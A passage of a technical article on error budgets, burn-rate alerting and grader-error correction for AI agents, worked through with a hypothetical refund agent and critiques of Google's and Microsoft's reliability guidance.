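A weighted budget gives managers a single number and improves on a plain count, in which a typing error and a leaked address count the same. *AI Agent Reliability Engineering in 2026*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends considering the severity of each failure, because a failure that the user can retry is less serious than one that loses their work. If the weights were estimates of financial loss, the weighted total would be the estimated total loss, which the marginal rule requires.

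Bajaj's weights make one critical failure equal to six low-severity ones, but they are not estimates of loss. Suppose the refund agent has a budget of 150 weighted failures. In March it sends 240 badly worded replies, which are low-severity failures, and uses 80% of the budget. In April the team fixes the wording, but a new fault makes the agent send 40 customers' addresses to strangers. These critical failures also use 80% of the budget, so the two months look the same in the report.

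Many trivial successes can hide serious errors too. If the agent makes 60 critical errors in 30,000 refunds, it has 6 weighted failures per 1,000 tasks, or 120% of the customer-facing budget. If it also answers 70,000 questions about delivery dates, all correctly, the same 60 errors come to 1.8 weighted failures per 1,000 tasks, or 36% of the budget. The status changes from breached to healthy, although refunds are no safer.

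Much heavier weights would make critical failures harder to hide. But if each one counted as 1,000, a single critical failure would exhaust the refund agent's budget, and the shop would in effect have a separate rule for them.

Pooling different kinds of failure is riskier still when the budget controls what the agent may do. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents in companies, counts hallucinated actions, policy breaches and cost overruns against a single budget, and gives the agent more autonomy while enough of that budget remains. An agent could therefore gain autonomy while breaching policy more often, if it also had fewer cost overruns.

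Separate budgets prevent such exchanges. Google argues for treating failures differently, using the example of an app that stores contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers should fix the fault quickly. But if the same number of errors show one user's private contacts to another, it may be right to shut down the whole service during the investigation.

The refund agent's 900 permitted errors could be split into 750 minor ones, such as amounts wrong by less than $5, and 150 serious ones, such as larger overpayments. Having few minor errors in a month would then not raise the limit on serious ones. Some failures may be too harmful to have an error budget. The shop could also count refunds and delivery questions separately. Google similarly suggests separate objectives for different groups of customers, with 99.99% availability for paying customers and 99.9% for nonpaying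 ones.

Serious errors are rare, so a separate budget for them relies on small counts, which are harder to interpret. But two or three budgets are still easy to follow, and they are safer than one weighted sum when an agent's errors can do very different amounts of harm.

Under either system, someone has to decide how severe each error is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a language model to read the record of a run and score each error from 0 to 10, then converts the scores to low, medium or high severity. The model's instructions place rate limits (refusals because the agent has made too many requests) in the medium range. But for the shop, a rate limit that delays a refund by a minute is trivial, while a large overpayment may leave no error in the record. Rules based on the consequences, such as the amount of money involved, would suit refunds better.

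### Room between normal performance and the target

An agent that only just meets its target in an ordinary month can miss it because of one bad day. Suppose that, with its checks in place, the refund agent normally errs on 2.5% of tasks. That is 750 errors in the window, or 83% of its budget of 900. If an outdated policy document then makes 20% of refunds wrong for one day, the agent makes 200 errors that day instead of the usual 25. The total rises to 925, and the shop misses its objective.

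Random variation is a smaller problem. If errors are independent, it typically moves the monthly total by about 27 in either direction, which 150 spare errors easily cover. The shop needs spare errors mainly for incidents, and it can estimate how many from how often incidents happen. If it expects two incident days a month, it needs 350 spare errors. To get them, it must either reduce its normal error rate to about 1.8% or loosen the target to about 96.3%.

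Google's example leaves less room for errors than the refund agent's. In the four weeks that produced the 97% target, the mobile game had 105,388 failed requests, which is 96% of what the target allows. The same chapter describes a bad release that caused 14,066 errors. Unless the four weeks already included a release like that, adding one would have broken the objective. Rounding down current performance is therefore a poor way to create room for errors.

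The Basel rules deliberately let a model stay in the green zone with up to four exceptions in 250 days, although an accurate model would average 2.5. An accurate model would still have five or more in about 11% of years by chance. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) explains that the zone boundaries balance the risk of rejecting an accurate model against the risk of accepting an inaccurate one.

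A service can also exceed its target by too much. Google aims to exceed its targets, "but not by much", because a large surplus means engineers could have spent their time on something else. Users may also come to rely on the better performance. Google dealt with this by planning outages of Chubby, an internal service that had been available more often than promised. Since a shop can't issue wrong refunds on purpose to remind people to check them, it can instead tighten the target or tell staff and customers what error rate to expect.

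### Who should agree to the number

At Google, three groups have to accept an objective. Product managers agree that performance below the objective would be unacceptable to users and worth engineering time to fix. Developers agree to reduce the risk to users if the error budget runs out. The team that runs the service agrees that it can meet the target without burning out. Someone with the authority to trade reliability against new features then owns the objective, usually the product manager, or the chief technology officer in a small company.

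Agents that move money or affect people's rights need more people involved in the decision. Bajaj considers choosing the risk class a business and legal decision that legal, compliance, product and machine-learning teams should make together before anyone selects a model. That order is sound, because a team that has already chosen a model will be tempted to pick a target the model meets. For EU financial firms, the text of DORA in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II* makes the management body responsible for determining the firm's tolerance for technology risk.

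None of these lists includes the customers affected by the errors. Product managers are supposed to represent users, but they are also responsible for costs and sales, and refunding a customer too little costs the shop nothing until the customer complains. The shop could interview customers who received wrong refunds, or ask a consumer organisation to review the target. It should at least record what each type of error costs both the customer and the shop.

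### The written record and when to revise it

Google's record of an objective lists its authors, technical reviewers and approvers, the dates of approval and next review, and the reasons for the number. It also describes the service and how the team measures the indicator and calculates the budget. For an agent, the record should also include the grader version, the severity rules, and the model and instructions in use when the team measured normal performance. Without these, nobody can tell later whether the agent changed or the measurement did.

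OpenSLO is an open format for writing objectives as text files that software can read. Nobl9's *OpenSLO* describes it as designed for Git, a system that records every change to a set of files. Nobl9 helped found the project. The refund agent's objective might look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: openslo/v1
kind: SLO
metadata:
  name: refund-correctness
spec:
  description: Refund tasks with a correct final result
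  service: refund-agent
  indicatorRef: refund-tasks-correct
  timeWindow:
    - duration: 30d
      isRolling: true
  budgetingMethod: Occurrences
  objectives:
    - target: 0.97
```

"Occurrences" means the budget counts events instead of periods of time. If someone changes 0.97 to 0.96, Git records who did it and when, and the shop can require the approvers to accept the change before it takes effect. The file does not include the reason for the 97% target, so it needs a link to the fuller record. The format accepts only targets below 1, so it cannot express an objective of no failures.

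Monitoring products may support only part of the format. Dash0, for example, accepts one objective per file, so separate budgets for minor and serious errors would need separate files. It also accepts only a rolling 28-day window, so it would reject the 30-day window above. A 28-day window is still reasonable because it always contains four weekends. Over 28 days, the refund agent would have 28,000 tasks and a budget of 840 errors.

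Google suggests reviewing a new objective about monthly, then quarterly or less often after it has proved suitable. It generally advises tightening the target if the service meets it but users are unhappy, and loosening it if the service misses it but users are happy. The advice to loosen is unsafe for refunds, because customers who receive too much money are happy. A team that wants a stricter target than it can yet meet can track an "aspirational" objective alongside the current one, with no obligation to act on it.

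Agents also need a review whenever an important component changes. *AI Agent Reliability Engineering in 2026* recommends measuring the success rate again after a change of model, instructions or tools, and then resetting the error budget. The new measurement is necessary, but an automatic reset could lower the target whenever the agent got worse. If a cheaper model raised the refund agent's error rate from 2.5% to 4%, a reset might produce a 95% target, which the agent would meet comfortably while customers received 450 more wrong refunds in each window. The people who approved the 97% target should decide whether the saving is worth the extra errors.

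## When should an alert fire, and how urgently?

A 97% target covers a whole month, but the shop can't wait until the month ends to learn that it missed the target. An alert should fire while some of the error budget remains, and its urgency should depend on how fast the budget is running out.

### Burn rate

Burn rate measures that speed. It is the observed error rate divided by the error rate that the objective permits:

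burn rate = error rate ÷ (1 − target)

At 3% errors, the refund agent has a burn rate of 1 and uses its whole budget in 30 days. At 6%, its burn rate is 2 and a full budget lasts 15 days. Burn rate puts services with different targets on one scale. At a burn rate of 10, any service with a 30-day budget uses up a full budget in three days, whether that rate means 1% errors for a web service with a 99.9% target or 30% errors for the refund agent.

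The share of the budget that a problem uses depends on its burn rate and on how long it lasts. With steady traffic and a 30-day period, which has 720 hours:

share of budget used = burn rate × hours ÷ 720

An alert calculates the average error rate over a recent window, such as the past hour, and fires when that average passes a threshold. If a service had no errors and then began to fail at a constant rate, the average would take some time to get there:

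detection time = window × threshold error rate ÷ actual error rate

With a one-hour window and a 10% threshold, for example, a total failure triggers the alert after six minutes and a 20% error rate triggers it after 30 minutes.

Google also considers reset time, which is how long an alert keeps firing after the problem ends. If the reset time is long, engineers can't tell whether their repair worked, and they may overlook a new problem that starts in the meantime.

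### Six ways to set the alert

Google works through six methods for a service with a 99.9% target. It rejects the first three and recommends the last.

The simplest method is the ten-minute rule described earlier, with its 0.1% threshold. It detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds, but its precision is poor.

A longer window improves precision. With a 36-hour window and the same 0.1% threshold, the alert fires only after an event has used 5% of the budget. It still detects a total outage in 2 minutes and 10 seconds. But the outage then stays in the average for 36 hours, so the alert keeps firing for most of that time even if engineers fix the fault immediately.

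Another way to ignore brief problems is to keep a short window and require the error rate to stay high for an hour before the alert fires. The alert then takes an hour to fire whether the failure is mild or severe, and a total outage would use 140% of the monthly budget in that time. The timer also restarts whenever the error rate drops below the threshold. In Google's example, a service fails completely for five minutes in every ten. An alert that waits ten minutes never fires, even though each failure uses almost 12% of the budget.

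The fourth method uses burn rate. It keeps a one-hour window and raises the threshold so that the alert fires when the service has used 5% of its budget within the hour. That requires a burn rate of 0.05 × 720 ÷ 1 = 36, or an error rate of 3.6%. A total outage still takes 2 minutes and 10 seconds to detect, because the alert fires at the same 5% of the budget, but the reset time falls from 36 hours to 58 minutes. The method's weakness is recall, since a burn rate of 35 never triggers the alert even though it would exhaust the budget in 20.5 hours.

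The fifth method therefore combines several burn rates, with short windows for severe failures and long windows for mild ones. This restores recall, but the longest window is three days, so an alert may keep firing for days after a repair. One severe failure can also trigger every alert unless the monitoring system suppresses duplicates.

The sixth method, which Google recommends, adds a second, shorter window to each alert to bring the reset time down.

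### Where 14.4, 6 and 1 come from

To set these alerts, a team chooses how much of the budget a problem may use before someone hears about it, and over what window. The burn rate then follows:

threshold burn rate = share of budget × 720 ÷ window in hours

Google suggests paging someone when a service uses 2% of its budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket when it uses 10% in three days. The thresholds are therefore:

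- 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4
- 0.05 × 720 ÷ 6 = 6
- 0.10 × 720 ÷ 72 = 1

Its full set of rules includes another ticket for 10% in 24 hours, which is a burn rate of 3.

| Budget used | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | Page |
| 10% | 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | Ticket |
| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | Ticket |

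The two levels of urgency are based on how long the budget will last. A full budget is gone in 50 hours at a burn rate of 14.4 and in five days at a burn rate of 6, so someone should act at once. At a burn rate of 1 it lasts the whole month, so the problem can wait for the next working day. The percentages are judgements that Google calls reasonable starting numbers, and it expects teams to adjust them to the service and to how many pages its engineers already receive.

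Each alert fires only if the burn rate is above the threshold in both its long window and its short window. The long window shows that the problem has used enough budget to matter, and the short window shows that it is still happening. Google's guideline is to make the short window one-twelfth the length of the long one.

The short window does not delay detection of a steady failure, because a five-minute average rises faster than a one-hour average. When the errors stop, the five-minute average falls below the threshold within five minutes and the alert stops. An intermittent failure is harder to handle because the alert may stop during each quiet spell.

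### The same alerts for the refund agent

The burn rates are the same for every target, but the error rates they represent are not.

| Burn rate | Error rate at 99.9% | Error rate at 97% | Error rate at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 over 1 hour | 1.44% | 43.2% | Impossible (144%) |
| 6 over 6 hours | 0.6% | 18% | 60% |
| 3 over 24 hours | 0.3% | 9% | 30% |
| 1 over 3 days | 0.1% | 3% | 10% |

For the refund agent, the fastest page fires when 43.2% of an hour's refunds are wrong. At about 42 tasks an hour, that is about 18 wrong refunds, or 2% of the agent's error budget of 900.

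Suppose a change to the model doubles the agent's error rate from 3% to 6%. The burn rate is only 2, so the problem raises a ticket but never a page, however long it lasts. This may surprise people who consider a doubled error rate an emergency.

A ticket is usually the right response. If quality starts to fall on a Friday evening and nobody looks at the ticket for 60 hours, customers receive about 75 extra wrong refunds. At the $20 loss per refund assumed earlier, the delay costs about $1,500, which the shop can compare with the cost of calling in an engineer at the weekend. But the ticket needs an owner, because at this rate the agent will use up its full error budget in 15 days without triggering a more urgent alert.

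The next table shows how the alerts would respond to four example failures. It assumes that the agent had been running at its usual 2.5% error rate, that tasks arrive evenly and that a grader judges each one immediately.

| New error rate | Burn rate | A full budget lasts | First ticket after | Page after | Wrong refunds before the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33.3 | 22 hours | 22 minutes | 25 minutes | 17 |
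| 50% | 16.7 | 1.8 days | 45 minutes | 51 minutes | 18 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 4.5 days | 2.1 hours | 5.3 hours | 44 |
| 6% | 2 | 15 days | 10.3 hours | Never | – |

The tickets come quickly because the agent normally runs close to its target. Its usual burn rate is 0.83, so the three-day average doesn't have to rise far to pass 1. Chance alone may therefore trigger some tickets. Chance has a larger effect in the short windows, because five minutes contain only three or four refunds.

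The outdated policy document from the earlier example, which made 20% of refunds wrong, would trigger a page after more than five hours. For a web service with a 99.9% target, the same error rate would trigger one in under five minutes, entirely because the target is stricter. A team that finds five hours too slow should ask whether a 3% error rate is acceptable, or whether some of those errors need a separate, stricter budget.

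A separate budget for serious errors makes alerts much more sensitive to them. If the shop allows 150 serious errors in 30,000 tasks, the target for avoiding them is 99.5%, and a burn rate of 14.4 means that 7.2% of an hour's refunds are seriously wrong, or about three large overpayments. Under the single 97% budget, three such errors in an hour would be far too few to trigger a page.

### Late grades

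A web service returns an error code with its response, but an agent's grade may come much later, and that delay adds to the detection time. If people review yesterday's refunds each morning, an alert can't page anyone within 25 minutes of a problem starting, whatever window it uses.

Late grades can also stop the alert from working properly. If the monitoring system files each grade under the time the task finished, the short window, which covers the last five minutes, contains no graded tasks, so an alert that requires both windows cannot fire. If it files grades under their arrival time, a morning's batch of reviews looks like a sudden burst of errors.

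The shop could base its pages on fast, automatic checks, such as whether the payment system recorded the refund the agent claimed to make. Human grades, which take longer, could feed the ticket alerts, whose windows are long enough to allow for a delay of some hours.

### A limit for lenient targets

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so burn rate has a maximum:

highest possible burn rate = 1 ÷ (1 − target)

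The maximum burn rate is 1,000 at a 99.9% target, 33.3 at 97% and only 10 at 90%. With a 90% target, the page at 14.4 can never fire. Google gives the same example, noting that a total outage would use only 1.4% of the budget in an hour, less than the 2% needed to trigger the alert. Any target below about 93.1% has this problem because its error budget is more than 6.9% (1 ÷ 14.4).

This matters more for agents than for websites because a 90% target, which would be unusual for a website, may be reasonable for an agent that drafts text for staff to correct. A team that copied the usual settings might believe it had an alert for sudden failures when it had none. The six-hour page could still fire, but only if the error rate stayed above 60%.

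One solution is to keep the same budget shares and lengthen the windows. The following settings, calculated with the formula above, would suit a 90% target over 30 days.

| Budget used | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Error rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 hours | 15 minutes | 4.8 | 48% | Page |
| 5% | 12 hours | 1 hour | 3 | 30% | Page |
| 10% | 36 hours | 3 hours | 2 | 20% | Ticket |
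| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Ticket |

With these settings, a total failure would trigger a page after about 86 minutes, when it has used 2% of the budget. An agent with 1,000 tasks a day would have made 60 errors by then, out of a budget of 3,000. A different window would not shorten this delay. It would only change how mild a failure could be and still trigger the alert.

If 86 minutes is too long, the team has to lower the share of the budget that triggers the alert instead. An alert that fires when 0.5% of the budget is used in one hour corresponds to a burn rate of 3.6, or an error rate of 36%. It would detect a total failure in about 22 minutes, after 15 errors, but it would also interrupt people for smaller problems. For crashes and timeouts, a separate availability objective of, say, 99.9% may work better. These failures are easy to detect, and the usual alerts would fire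 within minutes. The 90% target would then cover only the quality of the drafts.

Google strongly advises against choosing windows and burn rates separately for each service, because a large organisation would soon have too many settings to manage. Using just two sets of windows and burn rates, one for strict targets and one for lenient ones, would avoid the alert that can never fire and still be manageable.

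With a very strict target, an alert may come too late. At 99.999%, a total outage uses up the monthly error budget in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems have collected the data. Google recommends releasing each change to a few users first to prevent a total outage. If a release reaches 1% of users and fails for all of them, the budget lasts 43 minutes.

The same precaution can hide an agent's failure. Suppose the shop gives a new model 10% of its refunds and the model gets every one wrong. The overall error rate rises from 2.5% to 12.25%, a burn rate of about 4, which raises a ticket but not a page. The shop should measure the new model's tasks separately, because their burn rate would be 33.3.

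### Budget already spent

Burn rate describes only the recent past. In the earlier example, one day with the outdated policy document put the agent 25 errors over its budget. Once the shop corrects the policy, the burn rate returns to 0.83 and the burn-rate alerts stop. But the agent stays over its budget until that day drops out of the window, so the shop needs a separate alert on how much budget is left.

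OpenSearch, an open-source search and monitoring system, provides both kinds of alert: burn-rate alerts with a long and a short window, and separate warnings when a set share of the budget remains, such as 50% or 20%. OpenSearch's *SLOs* gives the example of 99.9% of generative AI calls succeeding over 28 days. OpenSearch's *Explore an SLO* lists burn rates of 14.4, 6, 3 and 1, the same as Google's. A burn rate of 14.4 for one hour uses 2.14% of a 28-day budget, compared with 2% of a 30-day budget, but the difference is too small to matter.

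The refund agent uses 83% of its budget in an ordinary month, so warnings at 50% and 20% remaining would fire permanently. A warning at 10% remaining, or 810 errors, would usually stay off unless something had gone wrong. The example also counts any request that returns no error as good, so its alerts would miss wrong answers.

### Microsoft's specification for agents

Microsoft has tried to adapt the whole method to agents. Its *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced a set of open-source tools for controlling agents while they run, and its *Agent SRE Governance* (2025) specifies how the toolkit should handle objectives, budgets and alerts. Version 1.0 of the specification is dated 28 July 2025 and was still a draft on 1 June 2026.

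It requires eight built-in indicators.

| Indicator | Default target | Default window |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 99.5% | 30 days |
| Tool calls that select the correct tool | 99.9% | 7 days |
| Response time, 95th percentile | 5 seconds | 1 hour |
| Average cost per task | $0.50 | 24 hours |
| Compliance with policy | 100% | 24 hours |
| Length of a chain of agents delegating to each other | At most 3 | 24 hours |
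| Hallucination rate, judged by a language model | At most 5% | 24 hours |
| Gap between predicted confidence and actual success rate | At most 0.05 | 30 days |

The list covers behaviours that an ordinary web service doesn't have, but teams still need to decide how harmful errors are rather than rely on the default targets. A 99.5% success rate would allow the refund agent 150 errors in the window instead of 900. If a team doesn't set an error budget, Microsoft derives one from the "strictest (lowest-target) indicator", although the strictest success-rate target is the highest one.

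A team also has to define success for itself. Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, the description of the software package, warns that conventional monitoring can show a healthy system while an agent approves a fraudulent transaction. But the complete example in Microsoft's *Agent Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial for the package, records a task as good whenever the agent's code finishes without a software error, so a wrong refund would count as a success.

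### An error in the burn-rate formula

Microsoft's written definition of burn rate is much like Google's, but its formula gives a different result. The formula divides the observed error rate by an "allowed error rate", which is the budget divided by the length of the budget period in seconds.

In the specification's worked example, the budget is 0.5% over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. In the past hour, 5 of 100 events were errors. The two calculations are:

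- Google's definition: 0.05 ÷ 0.005 = 10
- Microsoft's formula: 0.05 ÷ (0.005 ÷ 2,592,000) ≈ 25.9 million

Microsoft comments that at this rate the agent uses up its budget almost instantly. In fact, a full budget would last three days.

The mistake is in the units. The observed and permitted error rates are both fractions of events, so their ratio has no units. Dividing the permitted rate by the number of seconds in 30 days first makes the result 2,592,000 times too large.

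This makes the alerts useless, because they fire after any error. Microsoft's defaults are a warning at a burn rate of 2 and a critical alert at 10, both over 24 hours. If the refund agent made one error in 1,000 tasks in a day, its true burn rate would be 0.03, but the formula would give 86,400. The specification keeps the latest 100,000 events by default, and even one error among that many would put the result above both thresholds, whatever the target.

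With the formula corrected, the default alerts would be slow instead. The critical alert would fire at a burn rate of 10 for 24 hours, which uses a third of a monthly error budget, while Google's fastest page fires after 2%. If every refund started going wrong, the critical alert would take nearly seven hours to fire, after about 280 wrong refunds. Google's page would fire after 25 minutes and 17 wrong refunds. With a 90% target, the critical alert would fire only after every task had failed for a full day. The warning at a burn rate of 2 is more useful because it would detect a lasting rise to 6% errors within a day.

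Teams can define other alerts, such as one that fires when the burn rate reaches 14.4 over one hour. But Microsoft's alert format has only one window, so even a correctly calculated alert could keep firing long after the problem is fixed.

### A counter that one failure exhausts

The specification's budget counter has a similar fault. Microsoft sets the total budget to one minus the target, which is 0.005 for a 99.5% target, but adds 1 to the amount consumed each time a task fails. The budget is exhausted when the amount consumed reaches the total, so the first failure exhausts it.

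The worked example has nine successes and one failure, and reports an exhausted budget. The calculation never uses the number of events, so one failure among a million would give the same result. The result looks reasonable in the example because 10% of the events failed.

Microsoft's counter compares a number of failures with a percentage, without first multiplying the percentage by the number of events. The confusion is understandable because, as Datadog's *Burn rate is better error rate* points out, "error budget" can mean a percentage, a number of events or an amount of time.

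Microsoft also says the counter should never go down, even when old events leave the record, because it tracks all past failures. An agent that made one mistake in January would still have no error budget left in June.

The consequences depend on what the team has told the software to do when the budget runs out. Microsoft offers four actions:

- send an alert, which is the default
- freeze new deployments
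- reduce the agent's request rate
- open a circuit breaker, which rejects all calls to the agent

If the shop chose the circuit breaker, its first wrong refund would stop the agent until someone restarted it by hand. Microsoft also classes an exhausted budget among its most urgent incidents, which page someone immediately. After that, the alerts on the objective's status would stop firing, because they fire only when the status changes and it would stay "exhausted".

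Microsoft's documents are inconsistent about this calculation. The tutorial records 95 successes and 5 failures against a budget of 0.5%, then shows 5.0 consumed out of 0.005 but lists the budget as not exhausted. That contradicts the specification, and it would also be wrong under the usual definition, because a 99.5% target allows only half a failure in 100 tasks.

Microsoft does not seem to have announced a correction. In June 2026, its *Changelog* contained only a notice that documentation was coming soon. In September, the description of version 3.7.0 of the package, a public preview, still used a total of 0.005 with alerts at 2 and 10. Microsoft has also merged the package into a larger one, *agent-governance-toolkit-cli*. Version 4.0.0 of the larger package appeared on 30 May 2026, according to PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software.

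Released software doesn't always follow its specification, so these faults may not be present in every version. A team can check before relying on the alerts by setting a 99.5% target and recording 999 successes and one failure within an hour. That target allows five failures in 1,000 tasks, so the software should report a burn rate of 0.2 and a budget that is 20% used. If it reports an exhausted budget or a burn rate in the hundreds of thousands, the team should calculate both figures itself.

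## What if the measured error rate is itself uncertain?

The alerts described so far assume that the shop knows its agent's error rate. In practice, it has to estimate the rate from a limited number of tasks, often with a grader that makes mistakes, and it discovers some errors only weeks later. Any of these problems can cause a false alert or a missed one. The figures below for the shop's agents are again invented for illustration.

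### Agents with few tasks

Suppose the shop has a second agent that handles one task an hour, also with a 97% target. When a task fails, the error rate for that hour is 100%. That is a burn rate of 33, far above the paging threshold of 14.4 in both the one-hour and the five-minute window, so every failure pages someone. An agent with an error rate of exactly 3% meets its objective, but it would still page someone about 22 times a month because it fails about 22 of its 720 tasks.

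Google describes the same problem for a web service with 10 requests an hour and a 99.9% target, where one failed request uses 13.9% of the monthly budget. (Google gives the burn rate as 1,000, but an hourly error rate of 10% is 100 times the permitted 0.1%.) Google suggests several remedies, but each can hide something when the service is an agent.

The shop could add synthetic tasks, which are made-up refund requests with known answers. These are quick to grade, but they cover only situations somebody thought of. With nine synthetic tasks for each real one, an agent that got every real refund wrong and every synthetic one right would have an overall error rate of 10%. That is a burn rate of 3.3, which is too low to trigger a page, so the shop should measure the two kinds of task separately.

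Pooling several small agents also gives steadier figures. But if one agent in ten failed completely, the pooled alert would raise only a ticket, as in the earlier example of a new model given 10% of the refunds. Google advises pooling services that are likely to fail together, such as those that share a database. For agents, this could mean pooling those that use the same model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a mild fall in the quality of an AI assistant's answers on one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics didn't detect the fall at any of the three sampling rates tested, but one that followed each topic separately did.

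A longer window reduces false alarms but slows detection. If the page required four failures in 24 hours, an agent with an error rate of exactly 3% would trigger it on only about two days a year. But an agent that failed every task would take four hours to trigger the page, and one that failed half its tasks would take about eight.

Lowering the target to 90% would stop single failures from paging anyone but would also allow 72 wrong results a month instead of 22. Google warns that changing the target is a product decision because it also changes when the error budget policy applies.

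Google's last suggestion is to make each failure less harmful, for example by retrying automatically. Retrying is risky for an agent that might pay a customer twice, but the shop could hold each payment for a few hours so staff can cancel a wrong one. With only 22 failures a month, the shop could also file each one as a ticket for someone to read, and page someone only after several failures in a row.

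### Grading only a sample

The original refund agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, which is plenty, but the shop may be able to grade only 200 of them. If *e* is the error rate and *n* the number of tasks graded, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*e* × (1 − *e*) ÷ *n*)

At a 3% error rate, the 200 tasks graded in a day give a margin of ±2.4 percentage points, and the 6,000 graded in a month give ±0.4 points. An agent exactly on target could therefore have a measured error rate of 0.6% to 5.4% on a given day, which is a burn rate of 0.2 to 1.8. Even the monthly margin is about ±130 errors on a budget of 900.

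Sampling has little effect on the fastest page. The shop would grade about eight tasks an hour, and four of them would have to be wrong to trigger the page, which almost never happens by chance at a 3% error rate. Sampling has more effect on the ticket for a burn rate of 1 over three days. When the agent's error rate is its usual 2.5%, the three-day average exceeds 3% by chance about 4% of the time if the shop grades every task, and about 18% of the time if it grades one in five.

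These calculations assume the shop picks tasks at random. If reviewers pick the ones that look suspicious, the measured rate will be too high. The shop can still check risky tasks more often if it weights the results. For example, it might grade all 50 of a day's refunds above $200 and a random 150 of the other 950. Each of those 150 then counts as about 6.3 tasks.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

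Using a model to grade every task removes the sampling error but adds the model's own mistakes. Let *s* be the share of wrong results that the grader catches and *f* the share of correct results that it wrongly fails. Then:

reported error rate = *s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the agent's true error rate is 3%, and the grader catches 90% of wrong refunds but also marks 4% of correct ones as wrong. The reported error rate would be 0.90 × 0.03 + 0.04 × 0.97, or 6.6%, and most of the reported failures would be correct refunds. The burn rate would be 2.2 even though the agent is exactly on target, so the three-day ticket would never close.

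A lenient grader, by contrast, makes the error rate look too low. If it caught only half of the wrong refunds and failed 0.5% of the correct ones, an agent with a 5% error rate would appear to have a 3% error rate.

If the shop knows *s* and *f*, it can rearrange the equation to find the true rate:

*e* = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

In the first example, this gives (0.0658 − 0.04) ÷ (0.90 − 0.04) = 0.03. Rogan and Gladen published the correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The correction works only if the grader does better than guessing, so that *s* is larger than *f*.

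The shop has to estimate *s* and *f* by comparing the grader's verdicts with human ones, and a small mistake in *f* can change the corrected error rate a lot. With the same reported rate of 6.6%, the corrected rate would be 1.9% if *f* were 5%, and 4.1% if *f* were 3%. This is because nearly all the tasks are good, so even a low *f* produces many false failures.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the error rate from the model's grades without estimating *s* and *f* separately. People grade a random sample of the tasks the model has graded, and the shop calculates how much higher the model's rate is than theirs on that sample. It then subtracts the difference from the model's overall rate. Suppose people find errors in 20 of 600 tasks (3.3%), while the model marks 42 of the same tasks as failures (7.0%). The model's rate is 3.7 points too high, so its overall rate of 6.6% for the month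 is corrected to 2.9%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and uses the model's grades only to adjust it. The model failed 7.0% of the sample but 6.6% of all tasks, which suggests the sample was slightly worse than average. PPI++ multiplies that difference by a weight, about 0.4 here, so the estimate becomes 3.3% − 0.4 × 0.4%, or about 3.2%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The paper's formulas give the following margins for the refund agent, with 600 random human grades and about 30,000 model grades.

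| Method | 95% margin around a 3% error rate |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±1.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.1 points |

Two of the three corrections are less precise than using the human grades alone, because the model's false failures outnumber the real errors and add noise. PPI++ does better because it gives the model's grades less weight, and its estimate is as precise as one from about 900 human grades alone. This is a modest gain from 30,000 model grades, and a more accurate grader would give a larger one.

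Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the human-graded tasks contain a different proportion of errors from the live ones, whereas prediction-powered inference can then be biased. The shop could therefore add wrong refunds to the human-graded set to measure *s* more precisely. But this works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in both sets.

That condition may fail when the shop changes the agent's model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured *s* − *f*, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, it was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the same correction to two models made the better one look worse.

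The same could happen to the refund agent. Suppose a new model raises the agent's true error rate from 3% to 5% but writes clearer replies, so the grader wrongly fails only 2% of correct refunds. The reported rate falls from 6.6% to 6.4%, and the old correction gives an estimated true rate of 2.8%. The shop would conclude that the agent had improved. The shop needs new human grades after every such change.

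### How accurate model graders are on agents' work

Most studies of graders use harder and less clear-cut tasks than refunds, so their error rates may not carry over, but they do show how far a grader can distort a low error rate. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared three graders, including their own Universal Verifier, with human verdicts on 140 runs of a web-browsing agent.

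*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used a simulated support desk that issues refunds. Known faults were inserted into correct runs, so the right verdict was certain. One grader saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Another grader used the same model but saw every step and was told to check each one.

The last column of the table applies each grader's measured rates to an agent with 3% errors.

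| Grader | Wrong results passed | Correct results failed | Error rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, with GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 25% |
| WebVoyager, with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 45% |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 34% |
| WebJudge, with GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 58% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 34% |
| Mohammadi, reply only | 39% | 33% | 34% |
| Mohammadi, every step | 14% | 0% | 3% |

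With every grader except the last, the refund agent's measured error rate would stay above 18%, the level at which the six-hour page fires. The Universal Verifier almost never passes a bad run, so it is useful for selecting good runs, but its raw verdicts would be useless for a 3% error budget.

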